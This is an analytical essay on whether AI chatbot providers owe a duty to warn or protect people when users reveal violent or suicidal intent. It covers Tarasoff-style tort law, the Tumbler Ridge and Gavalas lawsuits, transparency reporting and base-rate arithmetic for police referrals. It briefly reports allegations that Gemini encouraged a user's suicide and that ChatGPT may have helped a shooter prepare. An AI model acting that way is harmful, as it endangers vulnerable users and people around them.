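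Even if Edwards is right about therapists, his result may not carry over to chatbots. Therapy can make a patient less violent, but nobody has shown that confiding in ChatGPT does. A man who stops telling ChatGPT about his plans for violence may be no more likely to carry them out, and he may lose some help with planning. But the provider would lose the chance to notice him.

### How closely a provider resembles a therapist

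The relationship is the weakest part of the comparison. A therapist accepts a patient, meets them regularly and takes responsibility for their care, whereas OpenAI lets almost anyone open an account. *Regents v. Superior Court* (2018) concerned a student whom a delusional classmate stabbed in a university laboratory. The California Supreme Court said that in a special relationship, one party usually depends on the other for protection, and the other has more control over the means of providing it. Someone who has confided in ChatGPT every night for months may depend on it in roughly this way, but someone who uses it to look up recipes doesn't. Closing an account also gives a provider very little control over the person who held it.

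Courts have been reluctant to find that an online service has the kind of relationship with its users that creates a duty to protect them. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a federal appeals court held that a social network owed no duty to a member who died after buying tainted heroin from a dealer he had met there. A chatbot is closer to a therapist than that site was, because the chatbot itself answers the user.

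Plaintiffs may not need a special relationship if the provider helped to create the danger. The California Supreme Court confirmed this in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), but also said that a foreseeable danger is not enough by itself to create a duty. If ChatGPT helped Van Rootselaar prepare, the plaintiffs could argue that OpenAI contributed to the danger, and the comparison with therapists would matter much less.

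Moderators and therapists also differ in expertise. Lior points out that even trained therapists predict violence badly, and asks how a company's moderators could be expected to do it well. The *Tarasoff* court answered the same objection about therapists by holding them only to the ordinary skill of their profession, and added that a wrong prediction isn't necessarily negligent. But moderators who review chats have no established profession to set such a standard. A court might use the company's internal criteria instead, which would be a little perverse, since detailed criteria would give plaintiffs more to use against the company than vague ones.

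The Tumbler Ridge case is close to *Tarasoff* in what staff knew beforehand. Moore thought his patient, Poddar, was dangerous, and Powelson overruled him. At OpenAI, some employees reportedly wanted to call the police, and the company's leaders decided against it. The California court let the claim proceed against Moore, Powelson and their employer, so an organization may still be liable even if a senior person disagreed with the staff who saw the danger. OpenAI can answer that the therapists allegedly concluded that Poddar would kill, whereas the company says it found no credible and imminent planning. Much will depend on what its reviewers wrote down in June 2025.

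The lack of an identifiable victim helps OpenAI. Van Rootselaar is not known to have named anyone she later killed, and the place she reportedly described was a shopping mall. That could defeat the claim under *Thompson*, but under *Volk* a jury might decide that other people in her town were foreseeable victims even though she had never threatened them. This problem is largely absent in suicide cases because the provider knows who is in danger.

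Lior thinks weaker confidentiality makes it easier to impose a duty on AI companies, because therapists have to break a professional promise to protect a stranger, while technology companies owe their users much less confidentiality. This is right about the law of privilege, but it understates two difficulties. Users may confide in a chatbot as they would in a therapist, whatever the terms of service say, so Clark's fear that people would stop talking applies to chatbot users too. Also, if the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, it forbids a provider to tell a threatened person what a user wrote, unless an exception such as consent applies. California protects therapists who tell both the victim and the police. An AI provider could usually tell only the police, and telling the police did not save Tatiana Tarasoff.

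Providers also work at a much larger scale than therapists. A therapist who worries about one patient can think it over for an evening and call a colleague. A provider has to sort through conversations from hundreds of millions of people, many of whom use violent language without meaning it, so even a careful rule would produce many mistaken reports.

### Lior's proposal for a narrow duty

Lior concludes that courts should still recognize a duty, but only for interactions that a company's automated systems have already flagged as dangerous. She expects companies to respond by making unflagged conversations inaccessible to their own staff, which would improve most users' privacy. A company could meet the duty by taking the steps she suggests for Google in the Gavalas case, such as restricting the user's account.

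She considers the Tumbler Ridge case relatively straightforward because people had reviewed the flagged content. Human review does seem a better trigger for the duty to protect than a flag. A classifier's score is only a reason to read the conversation, and if every flag created a duty, a provider would have to act on suspicions that nobody had checked. Once an employee has read the conversation and found it alarming, the company is in much the same position as Moore. Tying the duty to human review would also satisfy Mosk, who wanted liability only for people who had actually foreseen the violence.

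Her approach also avoids a difficult argument about whether a chatbot is a defective product. A jury may struggle to decide why a language model gave a particular reply, but it can more easily decide whether a company that knew what OpenAI knew in June 2025 should have alerted someone.

There are strong objections to such a duty. Companies might report anything doubtful to protect themselves, much as Clark expected therapists to do. The reporting law that British Columbia wants carries the same risk. Lior acknowledges that a legal duty could also give governments access to private conversations. She adds that human oversight has tended to weaken over time in other technologies, and a tired reviewer with 400 flags to clear may approve or dismiss them without much thought. Judges may also be the wrong people to design the rule. Clark thought such choices belonged to the legislature, and California's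 legislature later rewrote the rule in *Tarasoff*. A statute could protect companies that take a clear list of steps, as section 43.92 does for therapists. It could also make them liable for reckless reports, which *Tarasoff* does not do.

### Would companies stop looking?

A duty that begins when an employee reads a flagged conversation would give a company a reason to have nobody read it, as a reporting statute would. OpenAI could have banned Van Rootselaar automatically, without any employee knowing about her. That would have weakened the families' case without making their children any safer.

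Something similar happened with early online services. In 1991 a federal court held that CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory publication it carried but had not reviewed. Four years later, a New York court let a defamation claim proceed against its rival Prodigy, largely because Prodigy moderated its message boards. The safest course for a company was apparently to moderate nothing. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from most liability for what their users post.

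Lior sees the danger but replies that courts would probably not accept willful blindness from companies when there is clear evidence that serious harm can occur and already has.

This works against some kinds of evasion but not others. In American law, willful blindness usually means that someone believes a particular fact is probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. That describes a company fairly well if its software ranks a conversation among the most dangerous of the week and it tells its staff not to open it. It doesn't describe a company that never installed a classifier, which, like a telephone company, knows that some of its users must be dangerous but has no reason to suspect any one of them.

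The majority's rule in *Tarasoff* would close that gap by making a provider liable for what it should have known. But if "should have known" covered unread conversations, companies would have a reason to read far more of them, including those of people who had given no sign of danger. Mosk's version protects privacy better, but it gives companies a reason to avoid learning about threats. A workable compromise might be to let companies decide whether to scan for violence, but require those that do to have a person read the most serious flags within a fixed time, such as a day. The deadline would prevent companies from avoiding the duty by leaving flags unread.

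Companies also have reasons to keep monitoring that are unrelated to negligence law. They want to find fraud and child abuse material, and a company that switched off its violence detection would face terrible publicity if a user then killed someone. A narrow duty probably wouldn't end monitoring at OpenAI or Google, but a company with six employees and a companion app might well prefer not to know what its users say.

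### What the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs claim

The families and survivors are suing OpenAI in federal court in California. By September, 30 new plaintiffs brought the total to 37 claims against the company and Altman, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier accused OpenAI of walking away from mediation and said the province intended to join the litigation. Moon's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported on September 22 that the province had then sued the company over its failure to notify the authorities.

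The central claim is that OpenAI was negligent because it knew about the chats and should have told the police. The allegation that its investigators found a credible threat and recommended calling the police is especially important. If true, it would put the company in the same position as the *Tarasoff* therapists, who recognized the danger and did too little about it. It would also make the case easy by Lior's standard.

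Among the plaintiffs, relatives of the dead are in much the same position as Tarasoff's parents. Many of the new plaintiffs saw the attack, and they may rely on *Hedlund v. Superior Court* (1983), in which the California Supreme Court extended a therapist's duty to a small boy who was sitting beside his mother when a patient shot her. But that patient had threatened the mother, whereas Van Rootselaar is not known to have threatened anyone at the school in the chats that OpenAI reviewed. If the province seeks to recover what it spent on police, ambulances and hospitals, it may fail, because American courts often refuse to make a wrongdoer pay for ordinary public services.

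All of them would also have to prove that a report would probably have prevented the attack, and the earlier failures to keep guns out of the house make that uncertain.

### OpenAI's attempt to move the cases

*OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reported on September 18 that the company had filed dozens of motions asking the court to dismiss the cases so that British Columbia's courts could hear them. OpenAI argued that the shooting raised questions about the province's police, schools, gun rules and mental health care, and that the witnesses and records were there. This argument is reasonable, since much of the trial would be about what the RCMP knew and would have done. American courts also tend to give less weight to a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court. The argument against dismissal is that OpenAI is based in California,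 and its staff presumably decided there not to call the police.

Where the case is heard could greatly affect how much the families recover. British Columbia's wrongful death law has long limited relatives mostly to their financial losses, which are small when the victim is a 12-year-old. Canadian courts also cap damages for pain and suffering, while California juries can award very large sums.

A California judge could also keep the cases and apply British Columbia's law to some of the issues. The leading Canadian decision on duties to act is *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006). The Supreme Court of Canada held that the hosts of a private party owed no duty of care to a woman whom a drunk guest injured on his way home. The court distinguished the hosts from bars, which profit from selling alcohol and can be liable for what their customers do on the road. OpenAI would presumably compare itself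 to the hosts, while the plaintiffs could compare it to a bar that noticed a customer was drunk, told him to leave, and failed to recognize him when he came back through another door.

The court does not appear to have ruled on these motions by early December, but Owen (2026), in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, reported on December 5 that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley had ordered OpenAI to make the chats public. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) adds that she rejected most of the redactions. Faisal (2026), in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, reports that she issued the order on December 3 and set the release for December 8. Advice on tactics, weapons and explosives will stay secret, as the plaintiffs had asked.

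Faisal also reports that Corley rejected an argument based on the Stored Communications Act. That doesn't necessarily mean the Act excludes chatbots, because a judge could accept that it covers them and still hold that it doesn't keep court records sealed.

OpenAI's decision will look more defensible if the logs of the June 2025 chats read like fiction, and worse if they contain a plan. ChatGPT's replies matter as much as what Van Rootselaar wrote, because they could show whether the company contributed to the danger or only failed to report it.

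### *Gavalas* and the Section 230 defense

The suit over Jonathan Gavalas's death takes a different legal route, which Lior describes as mainly product liability. Gavalas's father claims that Gemini was defectively designed and that Google failed to warn users of its dangers, and his negligence claims rest on the same theories. "Failure to warn" here means failing to tell customers about a product's risks, as when a ladder lacks a safety label, not failing to warn a victim about a dangerous person.

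Lior suggests adding a duty to protect, arguing that the 38 flags gave Google ample notice. California precedent offers only partial support. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), an appeals court refused to require a psychiatrist to tell parents about their daughter's risk of suicide, although it accepted that he might owe the patient reasonable care. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the state's supreme court held that church counselors had no duty to refer a suicidal young man to a professional. Google could argue that a chatbot is, at most, another counselor without a license. But no one alleged that the counselors in *Nally* told the man he could join his lover by dying. If Gemini told its user that, ordinary negligence principles may be enough, and the flags would matter mainly as proof that Google had notice.

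Google and OpenAI may also invoke Section 230, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The law seems a poor fit for a chatbot's replies, since nobody else wrote the messages Gemini allegedly sent Gavalas. Two of its original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that it doesn't protect generative AI.

The Section 230 defense is more plausible against the claim that OpenAI should have reported Van Rootselaar, because she wrote the messages that alarmed its staff. Even so, *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016) supports the plaintiffs. The owner of a networking site for models allegedly knew that two men were using it to find women to drug and rape, and did not warn its members. A federal appeals court whose rulings bind Judge Corley held that Section 230 did not bar the claim, because a warning would not have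 required the company to remove or edit users' posts. Calling the RCMP would not have required OpenAI to remove or edit anything either. If OpenAI gets the cases moved to British Columbia, it will probably lose the defense, since Section 230 is an American statute and Canada has no close equivalent.

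## What transparency reports show

The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits may soon reveal what OpenAI's reviewers read about one user. For information about other users' cases, the public depends on transparency reports, which are companies' periodic figures on enforcement, data requests and disclosures. Companies first developed these reports for email and social networks, and the reports omit most of what a provider does after it flags a conversation.

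### Requests, emergency disclosures and referrals

OpenAI counts a search warrant for a stabbing suspect's ChatGPT conversations as a content request, and a subpoena for the suspect's name and payment details as a non-content request. An officer looking for a missing woman who has texted her sister goodbye may have no time to go to court, so he makes an emergency request. OpenAI may then release data without a warrant if it believes the emergency is real.

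These counts include only cases in which the police approached the company. When a reviewer reads a threat and calls the police, the referral isn't counted, because nobody requested anything. If the police then serve a warrant for the rest of the conversation, the user is counted under content requests. Adding referrals to requests would therefore count some users twice.

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 10 emergency requests and released data in response to one. These figures don't include referrals that OpenAI made on its own initiative, so they don't show how often it helped the police in emergencies. It may have made dozens of referrals in the same period. OpenAI's report also doesn't explain why the company released no data in response to the other nine requests. The police may have asked about an account that didn't exist, or OpenAI may have doubted that there was an emergency.

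Police requests for chatbot users' data are growing quickly. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 non-content, 146 content and 28 emergency requests for the first half of 2026, up from 224, 75 and 10 in the previous six months. Anthropic received only 20 non-content requests, two content requests and no emergency requests in the second half of 2025. It also received seven preservation requests, which ask a company to keep an account's data while the police obtain legal authority to see it. Anthropic normally tells users when a government asks for their data, unless it believes the law forbids this or there is an emergency.

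Section 2702(d) of the US federal criminal code also requires an official count. Each year, the attorney general must tell Congress how many accounts the Justice Department received voluntary emergency disclosures about, and summarize the basis for disclosure where the investigation closed without charges. The total should include referrals made under the emergency exception to the FBI, which is part of the department. But it also includes disclosures from phone and email companies, and it leaves out reports made directly to local police, such as Anthropic's in San Francisco.

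### OpenAI's count of referrals

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. No other large AI provider appears to have published a count of its referrals. Rijo notes that OpenAI's count omits the countries and agencies that received the reports, the kinds of threat, any arrests or charges that followed, and the number of users or conversations involved. It also isn't clear what OpenAI counts as one referral. If it reports a user to the FBI and sends more of their chats a day later, that could count as one referral or two.

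The most serious gap is the lack of a referral figure from before OpenAI loosened its criteria. Without one, readers cannot tell how much the new criteria have changed its practice. They changed it greatly if OpenAI used to make 20 referrals a quarter, but hardly at all if it used to make 180, in which event a case like Van Rootselaar's might still not qualify for referral.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and an update every six months after that. The report is meant to explain how OpenAI trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to violence and similar problems, with anonymized examples, policy changes and unspecified "relevant data". Bot Mutiny notes that the October announcement gave no figures for chats ended, accounts paused, accounts banned, or adults whom the age-prediction software mistook for teenagers. The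 report may include all of these, but OpenAI will choose the figures after seeing the results and could drop an embarrassing one from the next edition. The promise would be more convincing if OpenAI committed to a list now.

### Bans and successful appeals

Anthropic publishes the plainest figures on bans.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
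| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |

The success rate of appeals roughly tripled between the 2025 figures in Anthropic's January update and the 2026 figures in its July update, while bans rose almost eightfold. Appeals may have succeeded more often because Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned more people, or because its staff started to read appeals more carefully, and the figures don't show which.

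The reports also can't show how many bans were wrong, since there were only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans. If the only wrongful bans were those overturned on appeal, Anthropic wrongly banned about 42,000 accounts, or less than 0.4% of all those it banned. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, the number is about 1.2 million. The true number is probably much closer to the lower figure, because a spammer who loses one of a thousand accounts is unlikely to appeal, but this is a guess.

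Anthropic reports a total of 11.4 million bans but doesn't divide them by reason, so the total doesn't show how many resulted from flagged conversations. A ban for using Claude from an unsupported country counts the same as a ban for planning a shooting. Even several thousand bans for violence would make up less than 0.1% of the total, too little to notice.

OpenAI's transparency page lists no worldwide number of bans or appeals. The company does publish figures for the European Union, but they need careful reading. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company counts removing a post and closing the account behind it as two actions, and it counts warnings as suspensions.

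OpenAI's figures for speed can be misleading. For each broad category, it takes the median time for every subcategory and reports the median of those medians, regardless of how many cases each subcategory contains. Suppose it handles 10,000 cases of one kind in about an hour each, and has five cases each of two rarer kinds, which take 40 and 60 hours respectively. The published figure would be 40 hours, although almost everyone waited about an hour. The same method could hide a slow response to a common problem.

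### Reports of child sexual abuse material

The figures on child abuse material are more detailed. OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports covering 126,226 pieces of content in the first half of 2026. WIRED put the number of reports at 75,027 for the first half of 2025. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from matches with known images, 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new ones, and 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or an imminent risk to a child. These add up to 254 fewer than the total, and Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. NCMEC counted about 1.47 million reports from Google in 2023, but these covered all of Google's services, and the company doesn't appear to publish a separate figure for Gemini.

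None of these figures is a count of people. OpenAI may submit several reports about the same user or image, and its total includes supplementary reports. Anthropic's figure for late 2025 was 5,005 pieces of content, while its new figure is a count of reports, so the increase doesn't show that the problem tripled.

Still, Anthropic's breakdown helps readers judge how certain a flag is, because a match with a known image is much stronger evidence than a classifier's guess. OpenAI has gone further with its new image classifier. According to Newsroom America, one early user, invideo AI, found that one in four flagged cases led to a ban. OpenAI's (2026) model card, a technical description of the classifier, has sections on its known limitations and its precision in live use, meaning the share of flags that prove correct. Nobody has published a similar figure for the software that flags threats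 or suicidal messages. Reviewers can usually agree on what an image shows but not on what a user intends, which makes the error rate for this software harder to measure and more important to know.

### What social platforms publish

Social platforms have published figures on self-harm and threats for years. Snap's report for the second half of 2024 has separate lines for "Threats & Violence" and "Self-Harm & Suicide", with the number of reports Snap received, the number of accounts it acted against and the median time it took. Meta's quarterly enforcement reports give the number of posts about suicide and self-injury that Meta acted on and the number it later restored. Discord has broken down its account removals by reason, including self-harm, and given the results of appeals.

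Much smaller companies can publish such figures too. Jodel's *July 2025* (2026), a report from a local social app, lists 675,077 user reports about discrimination and violence and 475,876 enforcement actions, with an average resolution time of 31 minutes. An average can include some very slow cases, but no AI provider appears to publish even an average for flagged threats worldwide.

The table shows which worldwide figures each company usually gives. European law makes them publish more about users in the EU.

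| Figure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google, for Gemini | Discord | Snap | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | No | Total only | No | By reason | By reason | Mainly fake accounts |
| Appeals and reversals | No | Total only | No | Yes | Yes | For posts |
| Action on self-harm content | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Government and emergency requests | Yes | Yes | Only with other services | Yes | Yes | Yes |
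| Reports to NCMEC | Yes | Yes | Only with other services | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Referrals to police over threats | One quarter | No | No | No | No | No |

As the last row shows, AI providers can learn little about referrals from the older companies. Discord's *TCO Report 2026* (2026), which concerns terrorist content, describes working with the police "both reactively and proactively", but the company does not seem to publish a regular count of the reports it makes to them unprompted. Facebook's chief executive wrote in a post that the company had helped responders reach about 3,500 people, but that figure was not part of a regular series.

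Social platforms also mostly count posts, and they can deal with a post by removing it. A private chat usually has no audience to protect and no other user to report the message. Nearly every flag comes from software, so readers need to know how often the software is wrong.

Discord (2026) warns that most figures in its latest report are not directly comparable with earlier ones, because it changed the reporting periods and categories. OpenAI can avoid some changes like these by settling its definitions before the first Community Safety Report.

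### California's count of crisis referrals

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, will require companies that operate companion chatbots to publish a figure about suicidal users. The law defines companion chatbots roughly as AI systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. General assistants like ChatGPT serve both purposes, so companies could dispute whether the law covers them.

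As enacted, the law requires operators to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year, starting July 1, 2027. They must state how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. They must also describe their protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts and for stopping the chatbot from discussing suicide in harmful ways. The office will post data from the reports online.

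A "referral" in this law means that the chatbot gave the user the details of a helpline or similar service, not that the company told anybody about the user. ChatGPT's count of referrals could reach tens of millions a year if it gave a helpline number even once a week to everyone who OpenAI thinks shows signs of suicidal intent.

A count of crisis referrals would be hard to interpret. It could rise because more users were in crisis or because the software began flagging song lyrics. One person who saw the same helpline number 40 times could add 40 to the total, as Jonathan Gavalas might have. The law doesn't require companies to report how many different people received a referral, how many contacted the service, or whether an employee ever read the conversation. It also doesn't cover notices to trusted contacts, welfare checks or threats against other people. The published protocols may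 be more useful, since they would let researchers compare what companies promise to do.

### What the figures can't answer

Nothing the companies publish shows how many of the conversations that OpenAI flagged for violence in June 2025 were read by a person, or how many referrals to police proved mistaken. A parent in Tumbler Ridge might want to know the first number, and a man whose door the police knocked on because of a mistaken referral might want to know the second.

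Outsiders also can't tell how long referrals usually take, so they can't judge whether the nearly four days Anthropic took to refer the threat against its chief executive was unusually slow or fast.

Almost no information is available about what happened to the users afterward, though companies can collect at least some of it. Evan Spiegel, Snap's chief executive, told the US Senate in January 2024 that the company's 690,000 reports to NCMEC in the previous year had led to more than 1,000 arrests. That figure doesn't show how many of the arrests led to convictions or how many innocent people the police visited. If Snap can trace some results of 690,000 reports, OpenAI should be able to follow up on 200.

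### A minimum set of figures

A provider could answer most of these questions with six figures, published every six months and given separately for violence and for self-harm:

- the number of accounts that software flagged, and the number for which a person read the flagged conversation;
- the number of accounts that received each response: none, a message, an account action, a notice to a parent or trusted contact, or a referral;
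- the median time from the flagged message to the reading, and from the reading to any referral, along with the time within which staff finished 90% of cases;
- what the police had reported about each referral six months later: evidence of danger beyond the conversation, no such evidence, or no answer;
- the number of bans and referrals that the company reversed or corrected;
- the number of missed dangers that second reviewers found in a random sample of flags that had led to no action.

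In an invented example, software flags 60,000 accounts for violence. Staff read conversations from 24,000 of them, and the company acts on 2,000, including 300 that it refers to the police. The police reply about 180 of the referrals and report further evidence of danger in 45. Readers of a report with these figures could work out that staff had not reviewed 60% of the flagged accounts. They could also work out that the police found further evidence in between 15% and 55% of referrals, depending on what happened in the 120 cases without a reply.

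Second reviewers then reread 1,000 of the 58,000 accounts on which the company took no action, and find two that it should have referred. That suggests about 116 missed cases in total. Because this estimate is based on only two cases, the true number could be several times higher or lower, but it would be the first public estimate of its kind. Staff would have to read another 1,000 private conversations, most of them harmless, so the sample should be no larger than necessary.

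A provider should publish what the police found and let readers judge what it proves. "No further evidence" should not automatically count as a reviewer's mistake, because if officers find no weapon, the user may have been joking or may not have bought one yet.

Canada's Bill C-34 would require counts of police notifications, but it doesn't appear to require data on how long those notifications took or what resulted from them.

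### Whether publication would do harm

Most of these figures wouldn't help dangerous people avoid detection, because knowing that staff read 40% of flagged accounts doesn't tell a user which words raise a flag. OpenAI has already revealed more about its methods by listing the kinds of software it uses. Review times are more sensitive, because a man who knew that reviewers usually took three days might decide that he could safely plan an attack for tomorrow. Publishing the figures several months late would reduce this risk, since he couldn't be sure that reviews still took that long. Companies should keep the exact thresholds and warning signs out of public reports and show them to a regulator or an auditor instead.

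Publishing a very low reading rate could also encourage some people to risk getting caught. But it would alarm customers and legislators too, and the company would probably hire more reviewers. Keeping the rate secret protects the public only if would-be attackers overestimate how much the company reads.

Another worry is that small numbers could identify people. If OpenAI reported one Brazilian referral that ended with a detention and a release, anyone who had read the news would recognize the farmer. Statistical agencies routinely deal with this problem. CDC WONDER, the American government's online database of deaths, hides state and county counts below 10. A provider could do the same, combine small countries into regions, or report ranges. American companies already use wide ranges to report how many national security demands they receive, and OpenAI's figure for late 2025 was "0-249".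 A range of 200 to 249 referrals would reveal very little about any one of them.

The anonymized examples OpenAI has promised are riskier for users' privacy than any of these counts. A former partner or a neighbor may recognize a user from a description of his age, job and plan, even without his name and town. OpenAI could change minor details, or combine several cases and say that it had done so.

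## Weighing mistaken action against missed danger

Without published error rates, outsiders can't calculate how often a report to the police is right. They can still use invented numbers to illustrate how errors build up, and why a provider with good software and careful reviewers might report far more harmless people than dangerous ones.

### One correct report in eight

Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, and 1,000 of them are planning violence. If the software flags 90% of those 1,000 and 0.1% of everyone else, it produces 900 correct flags and about 500,000 false ones.

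Reviewers then read the flagged conversations. They escalate 80% of the planners and 1% of the harmless users, which leaves 720 planners and about 5,000 harmless people. If the provider reports all of them to the police, roughly one report in eight identifies a planner. The provider also misses 280 planners, 100 because the software never flagged them and 180 because the reviewers dismissed them.

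The result is poor because planners are so rare. Before any flag, the odds are about 500,000 to 1 against a given user being a planner. The software is 900 times as likely to flag a planner as a harmless user, and the reviewers are 80 times as likely to pass a planner on. Together, the two steps improve the odds by a factor of 72,000, but the odds are still about 7 to 1 against the user being a planner.

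Nobody knows how many users are really planning violence, and that number affects how often reports are right. If 10,000 users are, the same software and staff would be right in about six reports out of ten, but if only 100 are, they would be right in about one out of 70.

Rijo reported OpenAI's count of over 200 referrals in three months, which is far below the 5,720 in this example. OpenAI's reviewers may be much stricter than the hypothetical ones, or its software may flag fewer people.

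### When reviewers share the software's errors

The example assumes that reviewers can tell most false flags from real ones. That may be optimistic, because they see only the harmless people whose words looked most like a plan. A realistic thriller scene could fool the software and the reviewer for the same reason.

If reviewers referred 10% of the harmless users instead of 1%, the provider would report about 50,000 of them, and only one report in 70 would be right. Reviewers who see the software's score before reading the conversation may be especially likely to agree with it, so providers should probably hide the score from them.

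A second reviewer with the same training who reads the same excerpt would add little. Different evidence helps more, such as the user's earlier chats or a police record of a recent gun purchase.

### How well anyone predicts violence or suicide

Even trained assessors who know a person's history predict violence only moderately well. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of 10,460 patients leaving secure psychiatric hospitals in 12 countries. One common measure of accuracy is the chance that a tool gives a higher risk score to a patient who later offends than to one who doesn't, which would be 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect tool. On this measure, the four tools with enough data on violent reoffending ranged from 0.64 to 0.72.

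In the few studies that gave the figure, between 30% and 74% of the patients rated as high-risk went on to offend violently. Those rates are much higher than one in eight, but they come from a population in which about 12% of patients are convicted of another violent offense within two years. The share among ChatGPT users must be far lower, so a much smaller proportion of the users these tools rated as high-risk would go on to offend. The evidence is also weak, since Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the 50 studies at high risk of bias.

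Staff can predict violence better when they can watch someone and need to look only a day ahead. *Instruments for Short‐Term (24 h) Violence Risk Assessment*, a review of tools for adolescents in institutions, describes a checklist of behavior such as irritability and physical threats. The checklist identified 83.7% of those who became violent and correctly cleared 89.0% of the rest. This is some support for requiring a threat to be imminent, since near dangers are easier to judge. But a reviewer reading an old chat can't observe the user's behavior as those staff can.

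*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. The algorithms correctly cleared 91% to 95% of the people who did not go on to harm themselves. The hypothetical software clears 99.9%, but if it cleared only 95%, it would wrongly flag 25 million users.

Spittal and colleagues also calculated how one hypothetical algorithm would perform in different groups. In the general population, only 0.1% of the people it flagged would die by suicide within a year. Among people recently discharged after hospital treatment for self-harm, the figure would be 17%. They concluded that such algorithms are too inaccurate to use in deciding who gets help, and recommended assessing the needs of everyone treated for self-harm.

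These algorithms mostly used health records. A chatbot message such as "I've taken the pills" is much stronger evidence than a medical history, so the findings are most relevant to vaguer messages, which probably make up most of a reviewer's work.

### How often attackers reveal their plans

Software can detect someone planning an attack only if they write something that reveals it. Peterson, Erickson and colleagues (2021), in *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, studied 170 people who carried out mass shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019. Of these, 79 (46.5%) had told someone that they intended to do harm, including 12 of the 13 who attacked primary and secondary schools. Only 35 of the 170 had specifically threatened a shooting, and ten had revealed their intent online.

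Earlier studies, which used different samples, often found higher rates. One found that 58% of 115 public mass shooters had revealed their intent. In 81% of the 37 school shootings in a Secret Service study, at least one other person had known in advance.

These figures measure how many attackers gave a warning, not how many people who give such warnings go on to attack. *Towards a Functional Account of Mass-Shooting* points out that only a tiny fraction of the many people who show the same patterns of behavior commit a mass shooting. The figures also don't measure how many attackers would confide in a chatbot, because the data end before ChatGPT existed. People may tell a chatbot more than they would tell a friend, but the hypothetical 90% detection rate still seems high.

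Peterson and colleagues found that attackers who revealed their plans were more likely to have been suicidal or to have had counseling, and they suggest many such warnings are cries for help. If so, criminal charges could make the person's crisis worse, and a harsh response could lead others to keep quiet.

### A rule for deciding when to act

A provider can never be certain that a danger is real, so it has to choose the minimum probability of danger, p, at which it will act. Let B be the harm an action averts if the danger is real, and C the harm it causes if there is no danger.

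Acting has an expected benefit of p × B and an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. The benefit is greater when p × B > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose a needless message of support does 1 unit of harm, while a message to someone who is suicidal averts 100. The provider should send it if the probability of danger is above 1/101, or about 1%. Now suppose a needless police visit does 500 units of harm, while a visit to someone in real danger averts 1,000. The threshold for the visit is 500/1,500, or about 33%. The police visit does more good when the danger is real, but the message is justified at a much lower probability because a needless one does little harm.

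A stronger response has to be better than a milder one as well as better than doing nothing. With these numbers, the police visit is better than the message only when the probability of danger is above about 36%. Between 33% and 36%, calling the police is better than doing nothing, but sending the message is better still.

In the base-rate example, one report in eight was right. At that rate, reporting everyone the reviewers don't rule out is worthwhile if a correct report averts at least seven times as much harm as a mistaken one causes. Most people would think a murder is far more than seven times as bad as a frightening visit from the police, so one in eight might seem acceptable.

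But B is only the harm the report would prevent. If the police could stop one in ten of the attacks reported to them, B would be a tenth of the harm of an attack. C also has to include the harm from the rare visit that ends in a death, a forced hospital stay or an unjustified arrest.

The rule also implies that the threshold for reporting should depend on the threat. A provider should report a possible school massacre at a lower probability than a possible fistfight, because B is so much larger. OpenAI's phrase "imminent and credible" doesn't distinguish threats by severity, although the company's unpublished criteria might.

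### What delay does to the calculation

Delay usually lowers B, but how quickly depends on the danger. Many suicidal crises pass, or end in an attempt, within hours. A planned attack may be months away, and *Towards a Functional Account of Mass-Shooting* notes that worrying behavior often appears years beforehand.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the value of a police visit to a suicidal user halves every six hours, while the value of reporting a long-planned attack halves every three months. A message to the user loses less of its value than a visit because it can still help with their next crisis.

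| Response | C | B at once | Act above | B after two days | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message to a suicidal user | 1 | 100 | 1% | 20 | 5% |
| Police visit to a suicidal user | 500 | 1,000 | 33% | 4 | 99% |
| Police report of a long-planned attack | 500 | 1,000 | 33% | 985 | 34% |

After two days, a police visit over the original suicidal message is almost never justified, but a friendly email still may be. The report of the planned attack is nearly as useful as it was at first. Reviewers should therefore read possible suicide attempts first, even if a threat against a school looks worse, unless the threat includes a date.

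Waiting may also let the provider learn more, a benefit that a ban mostly removes. If a user has written about an attack next spring, spending a day on their earlier chats adds little risk and may show that they are writing a screenplay.

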